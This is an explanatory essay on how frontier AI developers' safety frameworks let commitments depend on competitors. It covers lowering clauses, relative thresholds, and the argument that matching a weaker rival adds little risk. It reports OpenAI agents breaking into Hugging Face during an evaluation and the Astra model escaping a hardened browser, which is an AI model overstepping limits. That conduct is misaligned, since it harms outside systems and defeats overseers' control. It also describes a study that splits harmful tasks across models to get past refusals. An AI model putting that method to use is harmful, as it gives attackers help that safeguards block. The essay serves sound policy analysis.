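# Safety commitments that depend on competitors: conditional clauses in frontier AI policies

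## Safety frameworks and the cost of acting alone

A safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer sets out how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. These risks typically include help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and AI systems that escape their developer's control. Most frameworks are based on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a model, such as filtering out misuse, delaying the model, or protecting its weights, the numbers that training produces and that a thief could use to run the model without restrictions.

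Some frameworks also contain competitor conditions, which make a developer's commitment depend on what other developers do. For instance, a company may reserve the right to lower its safeguards if a rival has weaker ones. These conditions respond to a real difficulty, since the developer pays for its safeguards while much of the benefit goes to everyone else. They can also give the developer an easy excuse for lowering its safeguards.

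### Where the frameworks came from

The idea took shape in 2023 at METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models and was then called ARC Evals. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) asked each developer to state what level of capability it could handle safely with its current protections, and when it would stop until they improved. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had published the first such policy a week earlier, on 19 September. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* described the company's protocols as ones "that we are unilaterally adopting". It highlighted the commitment to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever Anthropic's ability to build stronger models outran its ability to follow its safety procedures. OpenAI published a framework later that year, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024.

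Governments then took up the idea at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where the United Kingdom and South Korea announced that sixteen companies had agreed to a common set of promises. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced in the policy archive AGORA, commits each company to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, and to name the thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable. The companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep risks below those thresholds, and this promise does not depend on what competitors do. The companies still kept a good deal of freedom, since each sets its own thresholds and may change its approach if it explains why.

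Four more companies signed later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), last revised in December 2025, lists twelve companies with published frameworks: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. All twelve frameworks describe safeguards for deployment, but only nine use capability thresholds and only eight give conditions for halting development. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

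A developer can still find competitors that have published no safety framework. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running index, six signatories of the Seoul commitments had not published one, including France's Mistral and China's Zhipu, now called Z.ai. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute was still urging both companies, along with Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, to publish frameworks in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine leading companies.

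### One threshold and its safeguards

Most frameworks rely on if-then commitments, in which a developer promises to apply given safeguards once its own model passes a capability threshold. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped METR develop the idea, explained it at length in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). As Karnofsky puts it, if a model has capability X, then mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if it needs time to implement them. Part of the appeal is political. People who expect a dangerous capability next year and people who never expect it can sign the same commitment, because it requires little beyond testing until the capability appears.

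OpenAI's handling of its model Astra in the summer of 2026 shows how a company applies a safety framework. OpenAI's framework has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) defines a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

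On 7 August OpenAI determined that Astra might meet the Critical threshold. That possibility alone led the company to monitor all use of Astra with tools and move work on the model under its strictest security controls. As testing continued, Astra scored 100% on a benchmark for writing attacks on known flaws. The model might have seen the answers in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed vulnerabilities. Astra also did well on that test, during which it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by human experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra met the threshold.

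Because the "if" condition was met, OpenAI had to guard against malicious users and unauthorized actions by the model itself. It trained Astra to resist attempts to talk it into forbidden cyber work. In testing, the model refused 91.5% of such requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. OpenAI also limited the most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers and added monitors that can stop the model mid-task. Two days later, the company released the model, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

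OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the evaluations and judged the safeguards sufficient, as is normal under a voluntary framework. Still, under the commitment, a finding about OpenAI's own model created a duty that did not refer to any other developer's model.

### Who pays and who gains

OpenAI has been unusually specific about the delays and computing costs its safeguards impose. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. After that incident, but before the first evidence about Astra, the company decided to slow down. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Monitoring now adds roughly 20%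 to the computing cost of the work it covers. The company wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" and warned customers that the new checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

Safety measures add computing and engineering expenses, and restricting access or interrupting tasks reduces revenue. How a delay affects a developer's competitive position depends on whether its rivals also pause. If they do, the developers' relative positions stay the same, but if they carry on, the more careful developer may lose customers, staff and the income that would have paid for its next model.

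The benefits are spread much more widely. When a safeguard stops someone from using Astra to break into a hospital's network, the hospital and its patients gain most, even if they aren't OpenAI's customers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) likens safety research to basic research, which has high upfront costs and large benefits to others, and concludes that conditions favor underinvestment. The paper also notes that AI companies share a reputation, so one "AI Three Mile Island" could devastate the whole industry, including the companies that had been careful.

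Economists call this a collective action problem. Everyone in a group would be better off if all of them bore some cost, but each is better off leaving it to the others. Suppose, hypothetically, that five developers can each adopt a safeguard that costs $100 million and averts $500 million of expected harm, $50 million of it to each developer and $250 million to the public. A developer that acts alone pays $100 million to save itself $50 million. If all five act, each pays $100 million and saves $250 million, a net gain of $150 million. But a developer that holds out while the other four act gains $200 million and pays nothing. The public is best off if all five act, since it gains $250 million from each safeguard regardless of what the other developers do.

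The example assumes that each safeguard works equally well whatever the others do, which is often too generous. An attacker whom one model refuses can turn to another of similar capability. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a coordination problem, in which a company's safety measures are less effective if others lack comparable protections. It notes that companies make this point themselves, as when Google DeepMind wrote that its framework will reduce risk effectively for society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". The paper also describes how standards could weaken. Because companies define their thresholds differently and outsiders can seldom check them, one developer can adopt a weaker trigger while appearing to keep a similar commitment, and the rest then feel pressure to match it.

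The benefit of a developer's safeguards depends less on rivals for some risks than for others. For example, monitoring that stops OpenAI's agents from breaking into other companies' computers protects those companies from OpenAI's agents even if other developers are careless.

Safeguards also benefit the developer. Guarding a model's weights protects an expensive asset from theft, and businesses may pay more for a model that does not embarrass them. Karnofsky hoped for a "race to the top" in which developers would compete to build good safeguards if they could release powerful models only with strong ones. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) partly supports this hope. It models a market in which one company supplies a language model and several competing firms build products on it. Competition generally pushes those firms to invest more in safety than would maximize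 the industry's profit. However, the supplier, which is in the position of OpenAI or Anthropic, may invest too little because others capture part of the value its safety work creates. Tsoy's analysis also concerns safety that buyers value, whereas the worst outcomes that frameworks address would fall largely on people who bought nothing. Commercial motives probably give developers some reason to invest in safety, but more for reliability and data security than for protection against a pandemic.

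### Conditions on the model and conditions on rivals

If-then commitments and competitor conditions are easy to confuse because both contain an "if". An if-then commitment has the form "if our model can do X, we will apply safeguard Y". The developer can test whether the condition holds because it owns the model, and its duties grow with the danger. A competitor condition may have the form "if others do not apply Y, we need not either". This condition depends on facts inside other companies, and it can reduce the developer's duties even when the developer's own model is as dangerous as before. Suppose a rival had released a model with Astra's hacking skills and no safeguards in late August 2026. An if-then commitment alone would still have required OpenAI to apply every safeguard it had promised, while a competitor condition might have let it drop some.

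Karnofsky's paper offers a short sample "escape clause" for early voluntary commitments. The developer "may cease adhering to these commitments" if some actor who does not adhere to them "is close to building more capable models than ours". Karnofsky reasoned that incomplete enforcement could put responsible developers at a disadvantage in a high-stakes race. The clauses that companies have since adopted differ in wording and in what triggers them, and some instead commit a developer to match its rivals' safeguards or to delay while it is ahead.

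Such clauses date back to the beginning of safety frameworks. In its 2023 proposal, METR raised the concern that cautious developers would slow down while incautious ones rushed ahead, which could leave the world no safer or even less safe. METR suggested allowing a developer to continue past its limits only if it believed that the risk from others' scaling was unacceptably high and had exhausted other ways of preventing it, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would then have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its own scaling was no longer safe. Karnofsky's one-sentence sample clause includes none of these requirements, though the paper refers readers to METR for more detailed language.

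Competitors can also affect a framework less visibly, through the way it defines its thresholds. OpenAI defines its High threshold for biological weapons by how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, a fixed baseline. If the baseline were the tools available today, every release by a rival would increase the help a new model had to give before it counted as dangerous. *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, warns that fixed baselines could handicap a developer whose rivals take less care, and that moving ones may allow "risk creep", a gradual rise in the level of danger that everyone accepts.

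By 2026 competitor conditions had moved from proposals into the policies of leading companies. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, has an appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors". The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some cited conditions about competitors. Its reviewers complained of shifting standards.

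The case for conditional clauses is that a company that fears being overtaken will either refuse to make an unconditional promise or break it under pressure, so a conditional promise is the most it can credibly give. If that is right, there should be cases where a developer held back because its rivals did, or kept a burdensome safeguard that it would not have promised without the clause. The case against them is that some rival will nearly always be less careful, since some companies have no safety framework at all. A clause that any such rival could trigger would release the company from its commitment as soon as the policy was published. In that case, the record should show commitments growing weaker with little restraint gained in return. Much depends on how close a rival must be to trigger the clause, how much less careful it must be, and who decides whether it meets those conditions.

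## Clauses that let a developer lower its safeguards

A lowering clause lets a developer weaken its safeguards when a rival's are weaker. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all published one. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon can reach much the same result through relative thresholds, which define a dangerous level of ability by what a model adds to the tools already available. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025), Williams, Dreksler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a London nonprofit, reviewed the thirteen safety frameworks that existed in October 2025 and found that at least these six companies took competitors' models into account, explicitly or implicitly.

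All six companies consider marginal risk, the risk a model adds compared with a stated baseline. A developer can choose as its baseline what people can do without AI, the tools of some earlier year, its own previous model, or a rival's current model. If it chooses the rival's model, its own will look less dangerous as soon as the rival releases something similar.

### From an emergency exception to a general one

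The first clause that let a developer lower its safeguards appeared in the original version of Anthropic's policy, in September 2023. It applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as "a clearly bad actor" scaling up AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent unless someone stopped it, and only if AI itself would help with the defense. Anthropic might then loosen its restrictions, but only "in consultation with governmental authorities". An ordinary commercial rival with poor filters would fall far short of these conditions.

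In October 2024, Anthropic adopted a much broader clause, which no longer required the rival to be a bad actor or Anthropic to consult a government before acting. It kept the clause through version 2.2, published in May 2025. In version 2.1, the clause is in a footnote to the rule on how the policy may change. It applies if another developer passes one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or is "on track to imminently pass" one, without equivalent safeguards, and that developer's actions "pose a serious risk for the world". Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the danger would then be small, so it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". If it did, it promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and to "invest significantly" in persuading the US government to regulate.

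OpenAI followed six months later. Its first framework, from 2023, did not compare risk with competitors' models. The second version, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), added a section titled "Marginal risk". It lets OpenAI adjust the safeguards it requires in an area of risk if it can "rigorously confirm" that a rival has developed or released a system with High or Critical capability in that area without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's own. OpenAI must first judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to back up that claim. OpenAI said the last two terms were meant to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety".

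OpenAI gave the new section on marginal risk little prominence. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's post announcing the new version, opens with a sharper focus on specific risks and stronger requirements for reducing them, and the framework's change log lists marginal risk eleventh of twelve changes. Fortune (2025) nevertheless reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk". The text allows this reading because the clause covers Critical systems as well as High ones, but OpenAI would still have to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's and show that they were.

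Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, had no competitor condition either. The one it added in February 2025 was the widest of all, stating that the company's adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". This made the whole framework conditional on the conduct of the field, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI made particular safeguards conditional on a particular rival's conduct. It also did not require Google DeepMind to find that any rival's model was dangerous.

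In September 2025 Google DeepMind removed that sentence, which had appeared in the February version. It kept the observation that some safeguards do society much less good unless the whole industry adopts them, but did not claim a right to do less on that basis. It also kept a narrower lowering clause for security, meaning the protection of model weights against theft. The company may adjust its recommended security levels if a model's abilities are not "meaningfully different from other publicly available models that have weaker security". The reasoning is that a thief gains little from stealing a model if an equally capable one is easier to get.

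### What the terms allow

The table below breaks each of the five clauses into its parts. "Not stated" means the clause itself gives no rule on the point, although the company's general procedures may still apply.

| | Anthropic, 2023 | Anthropic, October 2024 to version 2.2 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An extreme emergency, such as a reckless bad actor about to cause global catastrophe | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and poses a serious risk for the world | A rival develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Other organizations do not adopt similar protocols | Public models of similar ability have weaker security |
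| Standard of proof | Catastrophe is "likely" | Not stated | OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" the facts | Not stated | Not stated |
| Who decides | Anthropic, in consultation with governments | CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer propose, board approves, Long-Term Benefit Trust advises | CEO or a delegate, advised by an internal group; the board can reverse the decision | Google DeepMind | Google DeepMind |
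| How far safeguards may fall | No floor stated | No floor stated | Only in the affected risk area, and never to the rival's level | Google DeepMind might not adopt the protocols at all | No floor stated, but only security may fall |
| What the developer must disclose | Its plans, to the governments it consults | The changed policy, before it takes effect, and the overall level of risk | The adjustment, and information showing that its safeguards exceed the rival's | Not stated | Not stated |
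| Other terms | AI must be useful in the defense | Press the US government to regulate | No meaningful increase in the overall risk of severe harm | Not stated | A separate ground: the benefits of releasing weights openly outweigh the risks |

Two of the triggers can apply before a rival has released anything. Anthropic's broader clause covers a rival that is on track to pass a threshold, and OpenAI's covers one that has developed a dangerous system. Before release, the rival's product may pose no added danger to the public. Anthropic partly dealt with this by requiring that the rival's actions pose a serious risk for the world. OpenAI dealt with it through the condition on overall risk, since it would be hard to argue that weakening the filters on a public model adds nothing to the danger from a rival's unreleased one.

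The companies also treat their own share of the risk differently. In its footnote, Anthropic assumes that its share would be small, saying it might lower its safeguards "because the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". OpenAI made the same idea a test that it has to meet each time. A test is better than an assumption, if only because someone at the company has to write down an answer, though the idea itself may still be wrong.

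In every clause after 2023, the developer decides whether its rival has met the condition. Anthropic had to change its policy to lower the Required Safeguards. The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, would propose the change, and the board of directors would have to approve it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body. Anthropic would also have to publish the new text before it took effect. But the CEO or the Responsible Scaling Officer would resolve any unintended ambiguities in the policy, and terms like "equivalent" and "serious risk" are open to a lot of interpretation.

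OpenAI can lower its safeguards under its existing policy, without amending it. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the CEO or the CEO's designee makes the final decision. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and may act without the group, which under the framework cannot "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review a decision and the board can reverse it, but OpenAI does not need the board's approval to proceed. Anthropic's procedure was therefore harder to complete, although OpenAI's clause has stricter conditions.

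OpenAI is the only one of the three to set a floor for its safeguards, but that floor is lower when the rival's safeguards are weaker. If the rival's filters stopped one dangerous request in ten and OpenAI's stopped nine, OpenAI could cut its rate to two in ten and still be more protective than the rival. Only the condition on overall risk would prevent this, and that condition depends on OpenAI's own assessment.

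A clause that lets a developer lower its safeguards matters most when the ordinary rule is burdensome. Under version 2.1 of its policy, if a model needed the next level of safeguards and Anthropic could not provide them or an adequate substitute, the company had to replace the model with a less capable one. If the problem was security, it had to delete the weights. It also had to pause the training of any model as capable as the one it could not secure. The company could avoid all of this by lowering the Required Safeguards.

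The most demanding rule in OpenAI's 2025 framework requires the company to stop developing a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The marginal risk section lets OpenAI adjust "the level of safeguards that we require", but the text doesn't settle whether this covers the halt. A lawyer for OpenAI could argue that it does, because the framework lists the halt among its "safeguard guidelines". The opposite reading is also reasonable, since the requirement to stay more protective than the rival makes more sense for filters and security than for a decision to stop.

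Neither Anthropic's footnote nor OpenAI's section requires the developer to restore its safeguards if the rival improves, though the developer could do so voluntarily. A careless release could therefore have a lasting effect on other companies' standards, even if the rival fixed its filters a month later.

OpenAI's framework also has a second, less visible way to lower safeguards. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the safeguards for an ordinary release are sufficient, it considers "the baseline risk from other deployments" by reviewing rivals' models that have crossed the thresholds and any public evidence about their safeguards. No rule requires the group to confirm anything rigorously, or OpenAI to announce that the comparison affected the decision. If the group concluded that modest filters were enough because a rival's model was already available, OpenAI might never need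 to invoke the marginal risk section, which sets a floor and requires disclosures.

### Thresholds that move with rivals' models

A relative threshold can also lead to weaker safeguards, even in a policy with no clause for lowering them. The developer may find that a model is not dangerous enough to require certain safeguards, so it has no need to waive them.

Whether a model crosses a risk threshold can depend on the baseline it is compared with. In an invented test, novices try to plan the production of a pathogen. One in a hundred succeeds with the tools of 2021, 20 succeed with a rival's new model, and 22 succeed with the developer's own model. The developer's threshold is an increase of ten successes per hundred. Its model adds 21 compared with the tools of 2021, which crosses the threshold, but only two compared with the tools available today, which does not. If the developer had released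 the same model before the rival released its own, it would have crossed the threshold on either baseline. Small increases can also add up. If three more models each added nine successes to the one before, 49 novices in a hundred would succeed, though none of the three models would have reached the threshold. The Frontier Model Forum warned of this "risk creep".

For biological weapons, OpenAI and Anthropic kept rivals' releases from shifting their thresholds by comparing a model with what was available in a fixed year. OpenAI used 2021. Version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy used the online resources of 2023 and assumed an attacker with funding, up to a year of time and no specialist training. OpenAI applied the same idea when it chose which abilities to track. An ability qualifies only if it makes possible some harm that people could not cause with existing tools, excluding frontier AI, so a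 rival's model cannot disqualify it. Because a rival's release does not move these thresholds, both companies needed a separate clause that would let them reduce their duties in response to one.

Meta's first framework, published in February 2025, instead sets its thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophic scenarios it identifies. A model reaches the critical level only if Meta determines that the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Below that level, Meta weighs a model's benefits as well as its risks when deciding how to release it. OpenAI credits Meta's framework as a partial source for its own criteria, but unlike Meta, it fixed the baseline.

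Read literally, Meta's test would place neither of two companies' models at the critical threshold if each could guide a terrorist through the same attack. Neither model would be necessary, because the terrorist could use the other one, although the attack would be impossible if both companies withheld their models. Williams and colleagues point out that Meta did not make clear how it applies the test. Meta might, for example, compare its model only with means that do not involve AI, in which case a rival's release would make no difference, but the words "this particular model" suggest otherwise.

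Microsoft and Amazon, which also published their frameworks in February 2025, used milder wording. Microsoft considers a model's "marginal capability uplift" over "currently available tools and information", and expressly counts open-weights models among these. This comparison is only one consideration in a broader assessment. Amazon asks whether a model gives "material uplift" beyond "other publicly available research or existing tools, such as internet search", and applies this test to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and to cyberattacks. A rival's chatbot is an existing tool on any normal reading, though Amazon may have had nothing stronger than internet search in mind.

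Relative thresholds give outsiders much less to check than the clauses in the table. The comparison with rivals is part of the capability assessment, so there is no separate step in which the developer confirms a rival's failings, asks its board for permission or announces a change. For this reason, OpenAI's marginal risk section, which drew the headlines, is in some ways more demanding than relative thresholds that attracted far less attention.

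### The same rival under each policy

A hypothetical case makes the differences easier to see. A rival launches a model that can guide a novice through making a known biological weapon, and users can get past its filters by rephrasing a request. The rival keeps the weights on its own servers. Another developer has an equally capable model with strong filters ready, and wants to know which safeguards it may leave out.

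If a careless rival released a chatbot with weak filters, a developer following Anthropic's 2023 policy could not drop any of its own safeguards in response. The rival would not be the clearly bad actor of Anthropic's example, global catastrophe would not be imminent, and releasing another chatbot with weak filters would not help defend anyone.

Under Anthropic's policy from October 2024 to version 2.2, the developer's model would still cross the threshold, because the baseline is the online resources of 2023. The strong filters would therefore be mandatory at first. But the rival has passed the same threshold without equivalent safeguards, and weak protection against biological weapons is a natural example of a serious risk to the world, so the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer could propose a lower standard. If the board agreed, the company would publish the new policy, acknowledge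 the danger and start lobbying the US government. The footnote would not prevent the new standard from being as weak as the rival's.

OpenAI's model would also count as dangerous, at the High level, because it is compared with the tools of 2021, which do not include the rival's model. OpenAI would have to confirm rigorously what the rival's model can do and how poor its filters are. It could then relax protections for biology but not for cybersecurity, and it would have to keep its protections stronger than the rival's and say publicly what it had done. Alternatively, the Safety Advisory Group could consider the rival's release when judging whether the planned filters were sufficient, and OpenAI might then make no announcement.

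Google DeepMind's options would depend on the date. In the spring of 2025, the company could have pointed to the rival as evidence that the field had not adopted similar protocols, and put off applying its own. After September 2025, the surviving clause would cover only security, not filters against misuse. If the rival guarded its weights well despite its weak filters, the clause would give Google DeepMind no reason to guard its own less carefully. But if the rival published its weights for anyone to download, there would be nothing left to steal, and Google DeepMind could lower its security level for a model of similar ability.

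Meta would ask whether the attack could happen without its model. It arguably could, because the rival's model is already on sale, so Meta's model would stay below the critical level. Amazon might conclude that its model gave no material uplift over an existing tool. Microsoft would count the rival's model among currently available tools and probably record a small marginal uplift, though other considerations could still lead it to require safeguards. If the rival published its weights, the comparison would clearly apply, because Microsoft's framework names open-weights models. None of the three companies would formally have lowered a safeguard. All three could still use the strong filters, and a company with a reputation to protect might well do so.

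### What was in force in December 2026

Anthropic no longer relies on the 2024 footnote. An appendix to its 2026 policy instead commits the company to restraint if competitors are behind or equally careful.

OpenAI's position is harder to establish because the company has published several safety documents since April 2025. On 28 May 2026 it issued the *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its obligations under California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. This framework has no clause that lets OpenAI lower its safeguards. If the remaining risk from a model exceeds acceptable levels, the company will not deploy it without further safeguards. For biological weapons, the framework keeps the 2021 baseline for the threshold at which a model meaningfully helps novices. But it did not replace the earlier Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) described as "the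 foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI said that the two frameworks together describe its practices.

OpenAI therefore has one framework with a competitor clause and another, written for regulators, without one. If it used the clause to relax its filters, it would still have to find the remaining risk acceptable under the second framework. That provides some protection, although OpenAI makes this finding too. A rival's conduct could also influence the finding, because OpenAI's assessments may draw on market analyses and "insights from other deployed models".

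Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds, and that much of the text dated from 2023. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. But when it rated Astra Critical under the framework on 1 September 2026, it linked to the April 2025 version.

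On 18 November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which does not appear to be the promised replacement. It covers research, internal deployment, external deployment and incident handling. According to a detailed summary on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring while it trains a model, then more on the model's own behavior and on filters as access widens. A model must pass a safety review before each new stage. In this account, the safeguards depend on a model's stage, not on what competitors do.

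The November document describes how OpenAI protects its models in practice. It does not seem to set new capability thresholds or new terms for relaxing safeguards, which the Preparedness Framework covers. As of early December 2026, the marginal risk section of April 2025 most likely still applies, pending the rewrite. The questions for the new version are whether OpenAI will still have to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's and announce any adjustment, and whether the clause can release it from halting development of a Critical model, which Astra has made a practical concern.

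The wording described here for Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon was current in October 2025, when Williams and colleagues compared the frameworks. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute found that Google DeepMind and Meta were among the companies that had weakened or dropped pledges to pause, so there is little reason to expect that either has adopted stricter terms since the comparison.

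## The argument that matching a weaker rival adds little risk

Clauses that let a developer lower its safeguards mostly rest on one argument. Anthropic relied on it in the footnote it has since dropped, and OpenAI still relies on it. It runs as follows:

1. A rival already offers a model of comparable ability with weaker safeguards.
2. People who want to cause harm can use that model, and will.
3. If another developer lowers its own safeguards, it therefore adds little risk.
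4. So the cost of keeping those safeguards is not justified.

The argument is strongest when the rival has published its model's weights. Suppose the model can guide a novice through making a known pathogen. Anyone can download it and strip out its protections, and nobody can recall it. A second developer has an equally capable chatbot with strict biology filters, which mistakenly turn away some vaccine researchers. An attacker whom the chatbot refuses can switch to the rival's model, losing perhaps an afternoon. The researchers lose a useful tool for as long as the filters stay, and the developer pays to run them. It could spend that money on something that reduces the risk whichever model an attacker uses, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

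*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a proposal from November 2026, applies the same principle to published weights. Under the proposal, an open model adds minimal risk if it only reproduces abilities that are "already cheap and accessible elsewhere". Williams and colleagues criticize the argument but grant that it seems reasonable at first, since a company may well ask why it should pay for safeguards that don't make the world appreciably safer.

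The argument depends heavily on what counts as a "comparable" system. OpenAI's clause applies when a rival has a system with "High or Critical capability" in the same area of risk, even if the two companies' systems are at different levels. In cybersecurity, a model that can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets counts as High, whereas OpenAI determined on 1 September 2026 that Astra had reached the Critical level. A rival's High model would be a poor substitute for Astra, so relaxing Astra's filters in response could help attackers a great deal. Only OpenAI's separate condition, that the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, would prevent this.

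### Whether attackers would switch

Judging a rival's model and its safeguards correctly is hard. Even if a developer does so, Williams and colleagues argue that lowering its own safeguards would leave the total risk from deliberate misuse unchanged only if three conditions hold. Attackers must know about the rival's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely.

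An attacker may not know which model is the most dangerous. Many people would try the best-known chatbot first, and some would give up if it refused. Switching models is usually easy, but moving from a hosted chatbot to a downloaded model takes hardware and some technical skill. This complicates the strongest form of the argument, because published weights stay available forever but are harder to use than a hosted chatbot, whose owner can still repair its filters.

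The risk added by matching a weaker rival depends heavily on how many blocked users would switch to that rival. Suppose *n* people try to misuse a developer's model. Its filters stop a share *b* of them, and a share *s* of those stopped get the same help from the rival. The number who get help is then *n*(1 − *b*) + *nbs*. If the developer weakens its filters and *b* falls from *b*₁ to *b*₂, that number rises by *n*(*b*₁ − *b*₂)(1 − *s*). The table uses an invented example in which 100 people attempt misuse and the share stopped falls from 90% to 20%.

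| Share of refused attackers who succeed with the rival's model | Get help under strong filters | Get help under weak filters | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 80% | 82 | 96 | 14 |
| 50% | 55 | 90 | 35 |
| 20% | 28 | 84 | 56 |

The argument holds fully only in the first row. Even if four in five refused attackers switch to the rival, weaker filters help 14 more people.

The share who switch probably varies with skill. A state hacking unit will have tried every model on the market, and another company's filters may do little to slow it. However, OpenAI's High threshold for biological weapons concerns novices with only basic technical training, who are the least likely to know which model would help them most or to be able to run a downloaded one. So the argument is probably weakest for the group this threshold concerns.

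### Using two models together

Attackers can also combine models, and a 2024 experiment showed that this can matter a lot. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt paired a strong model that refuses harmful requests with a weaker one that mostly doesn't. The attacker gives the strong model the hard but harmless part of a task and the weaker model the easy but harmful part.

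In one test, the attacker wanted working code with a deliberate security flaw. Each trial paired one of three versions of Anthropic's Claude 3, which wrote the code without being told about the flaw, with one of five open-weight models, which then added the flaw. The researchers used 100 programming problems with three possible flaws each, for a total of 300 cases. GPT-4 judged whether the finished code both worked and contained the flaw. For comparison, each model also tried the task alone, first in a single attempt and then in the same two steps.

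| Open-weight model | Alone, single attempt | Alone, two steps | With Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 0% | 10.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 0% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0% | 3.3% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 17.0% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 16.3% | 31.3% |

Claude 3 Opus alone scored 0% because it nearly always refused, and Llama 2 70B alone scored no more than about 3%. Together they produced flawed code in 43% of cases. The gain was much smaller when Opus was paired with Mixtral, which could already do a fair amount by itself.

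Other tasks gave similar results. For 130 hacking scripts that were harder to split by hand, the weak model generated related harmless tasks, the strong model solved them, and the weak model used those solutions as examples. In a single attempt, Mixtral alone succeeded 11% of the time and Claude 3 Opus about 2%, but together they reached 22%. In a test of generating explicit images of people in unrealistic settings, neither image model got above 2% alone, but the pair reached 30%.

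The experiment has clear limits. Language models wrote the programming and hacking tasks, and GPT-4 may have misjudged some of the code. The researchers did not try very hard to get past the strong models' refusals, so a determined attacker might have done better with one model and a good jailbreak.

Both sides can cite the result. Claude helped the attacker even though its safeguards stayed in place, so a developer could argue that refusals achieve less than it had hoped once a weak model is available. But the result also undermines the idea that a developer can judge the existing danger from the rival's model alone, since Llama 2 70B looked nearly harmless on this task until the attacker could also use Claude.

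Jones and colleagues did not test the situation that lowering clauses address, in which two models have similar ability and the second developer drops its safeguards. An attacker would gain nothing from having both models if they were identical, but two companies' models rarely are. One may be better at writing code and the other at planning, or they may have access to different tools, so an attacker who can use both without restriction can pick the better one for each step. Williams and colleagues cite the 2024 experiment when they call it unlikely that combining models brings no benefit, but the experiment supports that judgment only indirectly.

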